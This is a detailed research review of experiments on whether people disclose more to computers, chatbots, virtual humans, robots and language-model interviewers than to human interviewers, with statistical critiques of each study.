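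One can use that figure for a rough estimate. If job satisfaction follows a bell curve and 14% are dissatisfied face to face, the cut-off for dissatisfaction is 1.08 standard deviations below the average. If everyone's answers were 0.27 standard deviations lower, the cut-off would be only 0.81 below the new average and 21% of people would fall under it, which would explain seven of the nine points. Across the confidence interval, the share ranges from 18% to 24%, which would explain between four points and slightly more than the whole gap.

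This calculation is rough. Life satisfaction isn't job satisfaction, the experiment left out older workers, and the largest of many differences is likely to be somewhat inflated by luck. The in-person group also had higher shares of men and of people with fewer qualifications, so Wright and colleagues had to adjust for this. Even so, it seems likely that the interviewer accounts for about half of the gap or more, and that differences in who answered account for some of the rest.

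This doesn't prove that 23% is the true figure. There is no record of job satisfaction to check it against, and Butt and colleagues draw no conclusion about which survey is better. An interviewer may make people hide their discontent, but people filling in a form alone may also complain more freely than they would after some thought. A comparison by the Pew Research Center shows how hard it can be to tell which answer is honest. ICMA's *social desirability bias and mode effect* reports that people interviewed by telephone were 18 percentage points more likely than web respondents to say they were satisfied with their family life, and 14 points more likely to say that gay and lesbian people face a lot of discrimination. On the discrimination question, telephone respondents may have been sparing the interviewer's feelings, or they may have thought harder because someone was listening.

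People interviewed by video mostly answered like people with an interviewer in the room rather than like the web group, which suggests that physical presence is not the main reason interviewers change answers. Interviewees also gave rosier accounts of their lives than the web group on some questions they completed privately, on a computer the interviewer handed over or through a link during the call. The interviewer never received their answers to those questions.

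## Experiments that change only what people believe they are talking to

Replacing a human interviewer with a web form changes many things at once. In a belief experiment, everyone has the same kind of conversation, and the researchers vary only whether people think they are talking to a human or a machine. Any difference in disclosure should then come from the belief. But telling people about a human operator usually tells them other things too, such as that somebody is watching.

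### The SimSensei experiment

The 2014 experiment by Gratch and colleagues used SimSensei, a virtual human designed to screen people for mental health problems. It appears on a monitor and conducts a spoken interview, which starts with easy questions, such as where the person comes from, moves on to symptoms such as poor sleep, and ends with cheerful subjects like what the person is most proud of. It can also ask for more detail, nod, smile and offer sympathy.

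The researchers recruited 239 adults through Craigslist, an American classified-ads site. They told some participants that a computer controlled the figure and others that a person did, and they independently varied what actually controlled it. In some sessions software did everything, and in others a hidden operator decided when the figure should speak, ask a follow-up question, sympathise or nod. Some participants who thought software controlled the figure therefore had a human operator, and vice versa.

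After the interview, participants rated how much they had feared the interviewer's judgment. They also completed the impression-management scale described earlier and scales for self-deception and the system's usability. In the table, "computer group" and "human group" refer to what the experimenter told participants, regardless of whether a computer or a person actually ran the interview.

| Average score | Computer group | Human group | Test of the difference |
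|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of negative judgment | 16.54 | 18.61 | F(1, 130) = 4.90, p = 0.03 |
| Impression management | 56.29 | 59.76 | F(1, 141) = 3.88, p = 0.05 |
| Self-deception | 66.72 | 68.59 | not significant |
| Usability of the system | 72.46 | 68.54 | F(1, 141) = 3.23, p = 0.075 |

People in the computer group were less afraid of judgment and tried less hard to look good. The paper reports an effect on fear of *d* = 0.75, but this seems to be a mistake. For two groups of similar size, *d* is roughly 2√(F/df), where df is the second number in the brackets. That gives 2√(4.90/130), or about 0.39, and the paper's averages and standard errors give almost the same answer. The formula also reproduces the paper's figure for usability (0.30) and comes close for impression management (0.33 against 0.37). With an effect of 0.39, a typical person in the computer group was less fearful than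 about 65% of the human group, compared with 77% for an effect of 0.75.

The result for impression management is right on the conventional threshold for significance, so a few different participants could have tipped it either way.

Whether a hidden person or the software actually operated the figure made no significant difference to fear or impression management. This is evidence against the idea that human operators were simply better at putting people at ease. The operator affected only usability, which people rated higher with the hidden person (73.85) than with the software (67.16), probably because the software made more mistakes. Those mistakes did not seem to make people more guarded, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to use an imperfect AI interviewer.

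The exclusions are a bigger problem. The researchers dropped 21 sessions because the hidden operator had found out what the participant believed. They also dropped everyone who, when asked afterwards whether a human or a computer had controlled the figure, contradicted what the experimenter had said. The two rules removed 85 people and left 154, 77 in each group, so the second rule must have removed at least 64 people for not believing the experimenter. The software also failed in nine sessions. The degrees of freedom imply that the analysis of impression management covered 145 people and the analysis of fear only 134.

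Dropping the participants who doubted what they were told could account for some of the difference in fear. Random assignment makes the groups alike only before people decide whether to believe what they hear. People who accept that a stranger is controlling the figure from another room may be more suspicious, or more anxious, than people who accept that software can hold a conversation. The exclusion is still understandable, because people who don't believe a human is listening can't show how that belief affects them.

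The exclusions also limit how far the result applies. A clinic that tells patients its interviewer is fully automatic will also have to interview those who don't believe it. If SimSensei's participants are typical, more than a quarter of patients could be sceptical, and the average benefit of the announcement would probably be smaller than the benefit among believers.

### Was it the machine, or was it the empty room next door?

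Everything in the table comes from questionnaires. A journal article on the same experiment, with Gale Lucas as first author, added measures of behaviour. According to Pacific Standard's *I’d Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?*, an outside observer judged how willing participants were to disclose from their answers to sensitive questions, such as how close they were to their families. The researchers also analysed recordings of participants' faces. The computer group was more open by both measures, answering more readily and expressing sadness more intensely.

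This is considerably better evidence of openness than a questionnaire, but it isn't evidence of truthfulness, because neither measure compares answers with the facts. USC Today, the university's news service, nevertheless reported that people were "more honest about their symptoms".

The bigger problem is that the two groups' instructions differed both in whether a human chose the questions and in whether one was watching and listening live, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. The human group heard that the figure was "like a puppet" and that a colleague in another room would "be able to see and hear you on this screen" while she chose from a set of recorded questions. The computer group heard that the system took in sound and video, used speech recognition and calculated its best response.

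Some participants volunteered remarks suggesting that the audience mattered more than having a person pick the questions. One complained about the listeners next door and added, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there." Another would have felt more comfortable if nobody had been watching. Neither seems to have minded that a person was picking the questions. Someone in the computer group said they had shared a lot because "a human being would be judgmental", which fits either explanation. These are only a few comments, so they don't prove much.

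The researchers' theory was about observation from the start. Lucas told Psychology Today that virtual humans increase disclosure by making people feel that nobody is currently observing their responses (USC Institute for Creative Technologies, *Psychology Today Features Study Suggesting People Disclose More to Virtual Humans*, 2014). The design supports that claim fairly well, but it gives much less support to the popular version, in which people simply prefer to confide in machines.

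Two more groups would have shown whether participants were reacting to a person controlling the interview or to a person watching it. One group would be told that software runs the interview while someone watches on a screen. The other would be told that a person chose all the questions beforehand and that nobody is watching now. If the first group were as fearful as the original human group, the problem would be the spectator, and automating the interviewer would help only if nobody watched.

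The distinction matters in practice because a person can easily watch an AI interview. A hospital might have a nurse follow the chat live for safety. If people disclosed more in the SimSensei study because they thought no one was watching, telling patients about the nurse could remove most of the advantage, even though the interviewer is still a machine.

The computer group did not have complete privacy, because the researchers recorded everybody's face and analysed the recordings afterwards. The experiment therefore compared people who expected a live observer with people who did not. It did not test what happens when patients know that their doctor will read the transcript the next day.

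### Typed conversations with a supposed chatbot

In 2018, Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner published an experiment in which every participant chatted online with a human, but some thought their partner was a chatbot. They communicated by typing, so their partner couldn't see their faces. The researchers also had some participants talk about their feelings on something that concerned them and others describe their schedule for the day.

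Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health* reports that people who talked about their feelings were in a better mood afterwards and felt more optimistic, better understood and warmer towards their partner than people who described their schedules. They disclosed as much and benefited as much whether they thought their partner was a chatbot or a person.

The study in *Replika in the Metaverse* had 98 participants, too few to show that the label makes no difference. If the label had an effect of 0.39, the size of the effect on fear in the SimSensei experiment, a study with about 49 people under each label would fail to detect it about half the time. The result rules out a very large effect but is compatible with a moderate one in either direction.

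The result also applies to a chatbot that replies as well as a human does, because a human wrote all the replies. Ho's team used hidden humans because no chatbot of the time could respond well enough to emotional disclosure, and the Public Health Post account warns that real chatbots might not be as helpful. That objection is much weaker now, because Kleinert and colleagues found in 2024 that when students discussed emotional subjects with a partner they thought was human, answers from a language model created more closeness than answers from humans.

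A larger study also found no effect of the label, though it measured feelings rather than disclosure. In *Can Chatbots Ever Provide More Social Connection Than Humans?*, Folk, Yu and Dunn had 801 people share good news with a partner they believed was either a chatbot or a human. How people felt afterwards depended on whether the partner responded supportively, not on what they believed the partner was. With this many participants, the study would probably have detected a moderate effect. But people have little reason to hide good news, so the experiment can't show what happens when they strongly fear being judged.

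A similar doubt applies to Ho's experiment. If people can choose which worries to discuss, somebody who fears judgment can pick a safe one and talk about it at length. The amount of disclosure would look the same under both labels, even though the more embarrassing worry never came up. SimSensei asked everybody about the same symptoms, which made awkward subjects harder to avoid. Ho's later research did find differences between supposed chatbots and supposed humans, depending on the type of conversation, how the partner responded and which norms applied.

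### Sam and Chatbot D12

In the 2025 experiment by Warren-Smith and colleagues, participants disclosed more when told they were talking to a human, the opposite of the SimSensei result. Each of 22 adults had two typed conversations, in random order, with chatbots that followed the same script and asked about physical health, work, social life and personal goals. The researchers introduced one chatbot as "Sam", a human research assistant, and the other as "Chatbot D12".

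People wrote more to Sam and felt they had disclosed more. They also found Sam more comforting and more capable of feeling and acting. But they rated D12 as slightly friendlier, and what they wrote to D12 expressed stronger emotions, whether positive or negative. They trusted the two about equally.

Dolan reports that most participants suspected both partners were chatbots, so this was hardly a test of belief. The rule that Gratch and colleagues used would have excluded most of the 22 people from the analysis. Guy Laban, one of the researchers, accepts this and concludes that the introduction changed people's behaviour without convincing them. That fits the view that people respond to social cues automatically, but it also means the study can't show how people behave when they believe they are talking to a human.

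The partner introduced as human also had a friendly first name, Sam, while the other had an impersonal label, D12. People might write just as much to Sam if told it was a chatbot, and a third conversation with a partner introduced that way would have tested this. Everyone also talked to both partners, so they could fairly easily guess what the researchers were comparing. Dolan notes that some people may have acted as they thought the researchers expected.

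Even if the difference is real, longer answers may reflect politeness more than openness. Participants wrote less to D12 but expressed more emotion, which is hard to explain if they were hiding their feelings from a machine. Lower effort better explains the shorter answers, as it did for the students in Kleinert and colleagues' study who thought they were writing to an AI.

Ohio State University's *Research shows human conversations offer value beyond chatbots* describes a study by Jingbo Meng of 114 supportive conversations with actual chatbots or actual humans. People discussed their problems in more detail with humans, which agrees with the results on length. However, human supporters may also write differently from chatbots, and that difference could encourage more detail whatever people believe they are talking to.

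### Imagining the consultation

Alsaad and colleagues asked people to imagine a mental health consultation. People were most willing to disclose to a doctor in person and least willing to disclose to a chatbot, which appears to contradict SimSensei more directly. But comparing these two groups can't isolate the effect of the machine, because both the channel and the conversation partner differ. The people who imagined a doctor in person also didn't see the screenshot that the others saw.

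Only the two chat conditions test the effect of belief alone. They used the same script, but presented the partner as either "Dr. Johnny Doe", with a human icon, or "MindGuideBot", with a machine icon and an AI label. The chat doctor's advantage was 0.37 points (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.83). The interval includes both zero and a difference almost as large as the 0.93-point gap between the in-person doctor and the chatbot.

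The study gives slight evidence that people expect to tell a machine less than a doctor on the same screen, although the difference was not statistically significant. The published p-value of 0.150 is corrected for three comparisons, and without the correction it would be about 0.05. Many people also thought the on-screen doctor was a machine, so the experiment only weakly changed the belief it was meant to change. A more convincing doctor might have produced a larger gap.

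Even combined with the finding that people felt about equally uninhibited in all three conditions, this result doesn't really show that they felt free to speak but chose not to. Across participants, the scores for disinhibition and willingness had a correlation of 0.88, so the two scales were measuring nearly the same thing.

The scenario's question about hallucinations is far more sensitive than anything Sam asked. But the participants were online workers imagining someone else's symptoms, so their answers may mostly reflect their general opinion of AI in medicine.

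### Why the results differ

Averaging these experiments would not resolve the disagreement, because they measured different things in different situations. *Self-Disclosure and AI Conversational Agents in Healthcare Contexts* (2025), a meta-analysis, screened 2,197 citations and combined 21 quantitative studies to examine what contributes to disclosure to AI and which psychological outcomes may follow. A pooled estimate of that kind shows how strongly a feature is associated with disclosure among people who talk to an AI, but not whether they would have told a human more.

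A better explanation starts with what people expect of each partner. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked 1,894 people to recall a recent emotional experience and imagine sharing it with a human or an AI. Participants expected the human to be more judgmental (*d* = 0.71) but also more emotionally supportive (*d* = 0.43). They expected the AI to be slightly better at keeping a confidence (*d* = 0.17) and no better or worse at giving advice. Expectations about judgment and support were the main predictors of which partner people chose.

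The machine label therefore removes both the judgment people fear and the enthusiastic listener they want, so its overall effect should depend on what they have to say. Someone describing symptoms on camera has a lot to gain from less judgment, while someone with good news mostly wants enthusiasm. If so, the label could increase disclosure in one experiment and reduce it in another. An experiment that varied both the label and the sensitivity of the questions would test this much better than comparing separate studies.

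The effect should also depend on who takes part. In the study by Shi and colleagues, people who chose to talk to an AI expected it to be less judgmental than a human, but people who chose a human expected both to be about equally judgmental. The advantage of an AI interviewer may therefore be concentrated among people who already prefer to talk to one.

Samples differ a lot in how many people they are likely to contain who have much to hide from a human listener. SimSensei's researchers took anyone aged 18 to 65 with adequate eyesight. Kleinert and colleagues recruited university students and excluded those with mental health problems, those in treatment and those who abused alcohol or drugs. These exclusions were sensible for an experiment on friendship, but they also removed many of the people with the most to hide, so it is not surprising that the AI label brought no visible gain in openness.

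Being watched is probably the most important difference between SimSensei and the typed experiments. A supposed human in a chat window reads only what people decide to send, while the colleague in the SimSensei instructions could see them hesitate or start to cry. If live observation causes most of the fear, taking away a human who only reads text should help much less, which is roughly what the typed experiments found.

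The participants had little at stake in practice, since no diagnosis, job or licence depended on what they told the interviewer. Gratch and colleagues measured fear of a stranger's opinion, and a machine can plausibly reduce that fear. These experiments barely examine the fear of what will happen to the information.

Real and imagined disclosure may differ partly because talking to an AI changes people's minds about it. In two of their experiments, Shi and colleagues asked people to choose a human or AI partner, then randomly assigned them to a five-minute typed chat with one or the other, and people knew which they were getting. The AI's support did better than the human's only among those who had chosen an AI. But the conversation made people more willing to choose an AI next time, even if they had first chosen a human. Scenario studies record opinions before any such conversation, so they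 may understate how much people will tell a chatbot once they have started.

The year is the hardest factor to judge. Few people had held a fluent conversation with a machine in 2014, but many did so daily by 2026. Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day study with OpenAI in which 981 people talked to an AI every day. Participants' preferences shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations became personal. The machine label had its most favourable result in 2014, whereas its results should be better in recent experiments if familiarity has the same effect outside the study. Changing attitudes may still matter, since people have also learned that chatbots keep records, but the camera, the questions and the choice of participants seem more likely to explain the difference. Repeating the SimSensei experiment today, with the extra group that has a software interviewer and a human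 spectator, would help to settle both questions.

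## Faces, voices and bodies: virtual humans and robots

Everyone in the SimSensei experiment talked to the same animated face, whether they thought a person or a computer controlled it, so the results can't show whether they would have disclosed more to a voice with no face. The experiment therefore doesn't settle the researchers' concern that a humanlike figure could bring back impression management.

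### The same voice, with and without a face

*Why do survey respondents disclose more when computers ask the questions?* (Lind, Schober and colleagues, 2013) compared four ways of asking 235 respondents survey questions in a laboratory. One group met a human interviewer in person. Another listened to recorded questions on a computer that showed no interviewer. The other two saw an animated interviewer, whose face moved more in one version than in the other. Every group heard the same human interviewer's voice, and the animated faces copied that interviewer's movements, so the audio and animated versions differed little except in the face.

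Answers to ten questions differed between in-person and audio interviews, generally with more disclosure over audio. On most of the ten, people also disclosed more over audio than to either animated interviewer, so replacing the human with a computer was apparently not enough to produce the extra disclosure if the computer had a face. Lind and colleagues report some evidence that people's comfort during the interview helps explain the differences. That fits *Comprehension and engagement in survey interviews with virtual agents*, in which people acknowledged a virtual interviewer's remarks more often when its face moved more, but felt less comfortable with it and found it less natural.

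The choice of those ten questions probably makes audio look better than it is. Suppose the audio group happened to contain a few more heavy drinkers than the others. It would report more drinking than the in-person group, which would put the drinking question among the ten, and it would also report more than the animated groups. With about 59 people per group, if the groups were equal in size, chance differences like this could easily inflate the gap between the audio and animated groups.

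In *Using computer automated systems*, Pickard and Roster (2020) found a similar pattern with open-ended questions. They randomly assigned 158 students to an audio interview, an animated virtual human or a human interviewer, and trained judges scored how much the students disclosed. Students disclosed significantly more over audio than to the two interviewers with faces, taken together. Disclosure to the virtual human and the human did not differ significantly, although groups of about 53 are too small to show that the two are equivalent. The result agrees with Wright and colleagues' finding that people mostly answer the same way by video as in person.

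A still picture may work differently. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes an online experiment in which a chatbot appeared as a small stylised photo of a woman, a drawing of a robot or a plain circle. The human-like picture increased disclosure. Perhaps a photo that doesn't move or react makes the conversation friendlier without making people feel watched. *Applying an extended theoretical framework for data collection mode* cites mixed earlier results. In one study, a human-like interface raised social desirability scores compared with text, but other researchers found little support for such an effect in social surveys.

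In their experiment on actual disclosure, Zhang and Zhu also varied how human the chatbot seemed. Human-like design could make it feel socially closer, but it could also trigger the "uncanny valley" effect, the unease people feel about something almost human. The net effect on disclosure is therefore hard to predict.

### Small talk before the drinking question

A chatbot can also seem human because of how it talks. In *The influence of conversational agent embodiment and conversational relevance*, Schuetzler, Giboney and colleagues (2018) asked students how much they drank, using a human interviewer, a web survey or one of four chatbots. They analysed answers from 165 students, after dropping 33 who failed attention checks.

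The chatbots began with questions about classes and hobbies. If a student mentioned hiking, a chatbot with relevant replies might say that it had wanted to try hiking for a while and ask when the student had started. A chatbot with generic replies asked everybody what else they enjoyed doing. Both kinds then asked about drinking in the same words. Some chatbots of each kind also had an animated face.

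| | Drinks in a typical week | Days drunk in the last month |
|---|---|---|
| Human interviewer | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| Web survey | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Chatbots with generic replies | 5.9 | 4.2 |
| Chatbots with relevant replies | 4.4 | 2.6 |

Students reported significantly less drinking to the human than to the chatbots, but their answers to the chatbots as a whole did not differ significantly from those in the web survey. The method made no significant difference to what they reported about fruit, vegetables and exercise, which are less awkward subjects.

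The relevant replies reduced reported drinking in the main analysis, which adjusted for age and sex. Without that adjustment, the reduction was significant for days drunk (p = 0.019) but not for drinks per week (p = 0.110). Both p-values come from one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. Two-sided tests would give about 0.04 and 0.22.

Schuetzler and colleagues conclude that people give less accurate answers to a more capable chatbot. They acknowledge that they had no records to check the answers against, and their figures allow another interpretation. Students reported almost exactly as many drunken days to the chatbots with relevant replies as they did in the web survey. The generic chatbots were the outliers, with 4.2 days. Students may have been unusually honest with a dull chatbot, or may have taken it less seriously and typed careless or boastful numbers.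 The figures for weekly drinks fit the researchers' conclusion better. Students reported more drinks in the web survey than to the human, and with relevant replies the chatbots lost more than half of that difference.

Drinking was also only a mildly sensitive topic for these students. On a scale from 1 to 6, other students from the same population rated their comfort with answering truthfully at 4.67 for drinking and 5.16 for health habits. People might react more strongly to a chatty interviewer if it asks about something they are ashamed of, or they might not mind if the chat has put them at ease.

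The animated face had no significant effect, but it looped without responding to anything the student typed, so it is a poor test of the more lifelike faces that Lind and colleagues used. The face may still have changed the effect of the replies. If the researchers coded their statistical model in the usual way, relevant replies lowered reported drinking by 0.79 on the standardised scale when the chatbot had no face, but by only 0.24 when it had one. The difference between these two effects was not statistically significant, but it does make the general warning about capable chatbots seem less certain.

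In the *Comprehension and engagement* study, people gave more accurate answers to virtual interviewers that could explain what a question meant, a benefit of conversational ability that Schuetzler and colleagues did not test. A student who doesn't know whether a large glass of wine counts as one drink or two will give a poor answer even if he is honest. A responsive interviewer could therefore improve answers to confusing questions and still make people more guarded about embarrassing ones.

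### Nods and life stories

In *Exploring users' social responses to computer counseling interviewers' behavior*, Kang and Gratch (2014) reported that people gave more intimate answers to a more lifelike interviewer, which seems to contradict the studies of faces and voices. They asked 171 adults from the Los Angeles area ten questions, starting with their age and home town and ending with the last time they were sexually aroused. The interviewer was an animated figure that nodded as people spoke, a figure that stared without nodding, or a voice with no picture.

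The researchers also varied how much the interviewer revealed about itself. One version told a short story about its existence as a computer program before every question. Before asking what people felt guiltiest about, for example, it mentioned that it sometimes crashed at the worst possible moment.

Two coders sorted the statements by intimacy without knowing which interviewer each person had talked to. People who talked to the nodding figure scored 33.8 on average for moderately intimate statements, compared with 24.9 for the staring figure and 27.2 for the voice. The total number of words did not differ significantly, so measuring only how much people talked would not have revealed the effect.

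But the nodding figure's lead came almost entirely from the version that also told stories, which averaged 49.3. Its other two versions scored only about 26, no better than the voice. That estimate follows from the published averages, since each of the nine groups had 19 people. The same stories did not help without a face, since the voice that told them scored about 23.

The moderately intimate category covered attitudes, values and wishes, and the researchers' example is a person saying that they like to go shopping. The type of interviewer made no significant difference to highly intimate statements, such as feeling guilty about cheating on a girlfriend. Kang and Gratch therefore found that a friendly face with a back story drew out more opinions and preferences, but did not find that it drew out more secrets. This is compatible with the finding that people admit more when no face is present.

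Unlike the coders, participants rated their answers as less personal with the nodding figure (6.2 out of 8) than with the staring figure (6.9) or the voice (6.8). Kang and Gratch trust the coded answers more, probably rightly, but a researcher who had used only the questionnaire would have recommended the opposite design.

### Shy and self-conscious people

An animated face might be useful for people who find real faces frightening. The best-known evidence is *Virtual humans elicit socially anxious interactants’ verbal self-disclosure*, an earlier experiment by the same two researchers. Its 108 participants imagined they were interviewing with a possible flatmate, who appeared on normal video, on video with a filter that disguised the face, or as an animated figure. The questions again became very personal.

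Among the 36 people who saw the animated figure, those one standard deviation higher in social anxiety disclosed about half a standard deviation more (β = 0.48, p < 0.01), after the researchers controlled for self-consciousness. Neither video group showed a significant link between social anxiety and disclosure.

The analysis does not directly support the paper's conclusion that anxious people tell a virtual human more than they tell a real person, because it compared anxious people with less anxious people within each group. To support the conclusion, the researchers would need to compare anxious people across the groups, or at least test whether the link between anxiety and disclosure differed between them. The link can easily be significant in one group of 36 and not in another even when its true strength is similar in both.

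The experiment also provides little evidence about machines, because the researchers told participants that another participant was controlling the figure. Participants expected their partner to see them in the same form as they saw their partner, so those in the animated group thought their own faces were hidden, which alone could relax a shy person. But the filtered video also disguised people's faces and did not produce the same link, which is some evidence against this explanation.

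Kang and Morie (2013) asked 294 online workers about minor misbehaviour, either in text or through an animated character. In some versions, the interviewer admitted to lying before asking whether the person lied. Overall, neither the character nor the confessions changed how much people tried to look good. Self-conscious people gave less flattering answers than others in only one of the four groups, the one in which the character confessed (p = 0.024).

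The researchers call these findings preliminary. With four groups to check, the probability of at least one result below 0.05 by chance is about 19%. People who hear a confession also learn what kind of answer the interviewer expects, so some may have admitted to lies out of politeness. Schuetzler and colleagues mention research in which more humanlike agents made people with social phobia more anxious. It seems plausible that shy people benefit from talking to something less demanding than a human, but there is little evidence that an animated face helps them, and none of these experiments shows that it is better for them than no face.

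### A robot, a human and a smart speaker

Robots add a physical body, which might make people feel more understood or more observed. In the three Glasgow experiments by Laban and colleagues, every participant talked to a human, a Google smart speaker and a small humanoid robot called Nao, in random order. The questions covered topics such as money, relationships and health. The same researcher acted as the human interviewer and secretly operated both machines by pressing buttons.

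| Average words per disclosure | Robot | Human | Smart speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (26 people) | 97 | 132 | 90 |
| Experiment 2 (27 people) | 46 | 89 | 47 |
| Experiment 3 (61 people) | 86 | 127 | 85 |

People said more to the human in every experiment, although the difference in the first was not statistically significant. The robot's body did not lead them to say more than they said to a speaker on a table. In the second experiment, they used about the same number of words with both but thought they had disclosed more to the robot (3.9 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale).

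In the third experiment, the human's advantage over the robot was much smaller when measured by speaking time than by word count. People used 48% more words with the human but spoke for only 24% longer, and the difference in time was not significant. They seem to have spoken more slowly to the robot, at roughly 130 words a minute instead of 155, perhaps to help it understand them.

Neither measure shows that people revealed more to the human. The balance of positive and negative language mostly did not depend on who was listening, and the later analysis of themes and wording found much the same content across all three listeners. People could also talk at length about their social life or spare time without admitting anything embarrassing. The difference in words may therefore come from effort, as in the typed conversations with Sam and Chatbot D12.

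Fear of an audience is a less likely explanation. Participants told the machines less even though talking to them was more private, since the researchers had said that nobody would actively listen unless there seemed to be a problem. In two of the experiments, the human interviewer had another advantage because he ran all the procedures himself, so participants had probably met him before the interview began.

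The robot was also new to most participants, with between 72% and 89% in each experiment never having interacted with one. In an interview with Dolan, Laban says the pattern appears when people meet an artificial partner for the first time. People may talk more to a robot once it is familiar, or they may lose interest.

The most consistent result in the experiments with adults is that people admit more awkward behaviour to a computer without a face than to a human in person. Decades of survey experiments support this. Giving the machine a face or a body has not reliably increased these admissions, and sometimes seems to reduce them. Human interviewers do get people to talk for longer, though this tends to happen when the questions are open and fairly harmless.

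People's stated preference for a human or virtual interviewer depends on the topic. According to the University of Otago (2021), people in one of its studies generally preferred to disclose information to a human over an avatar, but showed very little preference either way on topics like depression and anxiety. Although this doesn't show what they would tell either one, it suggests that a general preference for humans is a poor guide to what people prefer on the subjects where clinics most need honest answers.

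Most of these machines were also very limited. Kang and Gratch's figures played recorded questions, Laban's robot followed a script, and the chatbot that talked about hiking matched students' answers against patterns prepared in advance. A robot or virtual human that can follow up on an unexpected answer might keep people talking for as long as a human does, but it might also seem more capable of judging them.

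### Children and robots

Young children may care less whether they are talking to a human or a machine. In one preliminary experiment, children aged four to six played follow-the-leader with an adult and with a humanoid robot. The lead investigator had told each child a secret and asked the child not to share it. During a break in each game, the adult or robot asked the child a series of five questions meant to draw out the secret. The children were as likely to tell the robot as the adult, and they needed a similar amount of prompting.

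The researchers wanted to know whether robots could gather information from children who may have been abused. Their measure is useful because it records whether a child revealed something specific, regardless of how much the child talked. But keeping an investigator's secret during a game is very different from keeping one about a parent, when a child may fear what will happen next. And if children were just as likely to reveal a secret to a human as to a robot, an investigator would have no reason to prefer the robot, except perhaps that it asks every child the questions in the same way.

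For *Can Robots Help in the Evaluation of Mental Wellbeing in Children?* (2022), Cambridge researchers had 28 children aged 8 to 13 each spend 45 minutes with a Nao robot. The robot asked about happy and sad memories from the past week, went through questionnaires on mood, anxiety and depression, and gave the children a picture task. The children and a parent or guardian had already completed standard questionnaires online, according to the university.

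This design compares what a child told the robot with what the child or parent had entered on a form, so it can't show whether the child would have told a human more. The form also came first, so a child might give the robot a different answer just because they had had time to think about the question. A parent's questionnaire is a useful second opinion, but it can't verify what the child said, because children can hide their unhappiness at home too.

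A parent or guardian and members of the research team watched the children from an adjacent room. A child who knew this might keep quiet about trouble at home however much he liked the robot, just as a SimSensei participant might hold back with someone listening next door.

*A Longitudinal Study of Child Wellbeing Assessment via Online Interactions* (2024) followed 40 children aged 8 to 13 who talked to a robot online in three sessions, at least a week apart. It tracked changes in their wellbeing and their opinions of the robot. Repeated sessions are a much better way than a single meeting to find out what happens once the novelty wears off. However, the questionnaires about the robot covered the children's anxiety towards it and its abilities, so the answers could show a child becoming more comfortable with the robot even if the child told it nothing more.

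## Trials of language-model interviewers in research

The chatbots in the earlier experiments could react only to answers their makers had foreseen. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can write a sensible follow-up question to almost anything a person says. Since 2023, social scientists have used these models to interview hundreds of people at a time about subjects like politics, work and money. The researchers mostly wanted to know whether the interviews produce useful research material, so there is far more evidence about how much people write than about what they withhold.

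### How the interviewer works

*Conversations at Scale* (Geiecke and Jaravel, 2025) describes a fairly simple language-model interviewer. The researcher gives the model an outline of topics, an opening question, a rough limit on the number of questions (about 30 in their examples) and rules for good interviewing. The model should ask open questions, request concrete examples, ask one thing at a time and never suggest an answer. After each reply, the program sends the model these instructions and the conversation so far, then displays the model's output as the next question. Once the model has covered the outline, it ends the interview by writing a short code, and the program closes the chat with a prepared message.

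In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) gave their model less freedom. The researchers wrote all the main questions themselves. The model had three separate roles: checking whether an earlier answer had already covered the next question, rewording questions to fit the conversation, and writing follow-ups until it reached a fixed limit.

A voice-based interviewer also needs speech recognition and a synthetic voice. As Tirumala and colleagues point out, systems that first turn speech into text have to infer the speaker's emotions from the words alone, so the model may not detect that somebody sounds upset.

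Unlike a web form or a recorded voice, a language model can explain a question, ask for an example and acknowledge what the person said. It can also ask people to clarify vague replies, but it doesn't always do so. In the first round of *AI Telephone Surveying*, when a person choosing between "very liberal" and "somewhat liberal" answered just "liberal", the AI could record "somewhat liberal" without asking which they meant. The researchers fixed this for the second round.

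Other errors come from how the model asks questions. *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* classified all 428 turns that a voice interviewer took in 15 interviews. Only 4.9% asked for more depth on something the person had said, while 27.1% were bare acknowledgements. Although the researchers had told the bot to ask one question at a time, 28.7% of its turns with a question contained several, and people often answered only the first. The bot could also be leading, as when it told one student that AI "could definitely speed up learning processes" before asking about possible downsides.

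In a classroom study reported in *AI Conversational Interviewing* (Wuttke, Aßenmacher and colleagues, 2024), research assistants counted an average of 72 violations of the interviewing guidelines per AI interview and 64 per interview by a student. The students committed 75% of the violations that involved suggesting an answer. The AI committed 67% of those that involved judging an answer, usually by praising it, and 88% of the failures to follow up on something surprising or unclear. People who have just been praised for a respectable answer may be reluctant to disclose something that would spoil the impression.

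Summaries are another source of error. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) warns that an AI-written summary may omit, reorganise or alter details, and recommends checking it where possible. For example, a summary that changed "I used to drink" to "drinks" would raise the reported rate of drinking without anyone having been more candid.

How often these errors occur depends on the model. Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Conversational Interviewing*, tried switching from GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5 shortly before a large study. GPT-5 asked so many follow-up questions that the interviews lost focus and ran far too long, so the researchers kept GPT-4o. Most of the trials below used GPT-4o or a weaker model, so their error counts are probably out of date. Their evidence on how people react to being interviewed by a machine may stay relevant for longer.

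### Compared with a human interviewer

The classroom study by Wuttke and colleagues was a small randomised comparison of six interviews by students and five by an AI, all about politics. Answers averaged about 52 words with the AI and 33 with the students. But the interviews by students were all spoken, while people could speak or type to the AI. Those who typed averaged about 21 words per answer, compared with 63 for speaking throughout, and only one of the five found the voice function good enough to use as their main way of answering. The longer average answer to the AI therefore seems to come from one or two people who talked a lot.

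Another student watched each AI interview for technical problems. The researchers acknowledge that this prevents them from testing whether people discuss sensitive topics more readily when no human is present. The study used much the same setup that the SimSensei experiment lacked, a machine interviewer with a human observer, but it had no unobserved group for comparison.

Guven and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison. In the same chat window, 41 university students typed to either an AI or a trained human interviewer, and they knew which one they had. The interviewers asked the students about getting help with their studies, including a time they had needed help but not asked for it.

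| Average per interview | AI interviewer (20 people) | Human interviewer (21 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 31 | 14 |
| Characters per answer | 112 | 150 |
| Total characters written by the student | 3,244 | 1,968 |
| Seconds to produce the next question | 3 | 39 |
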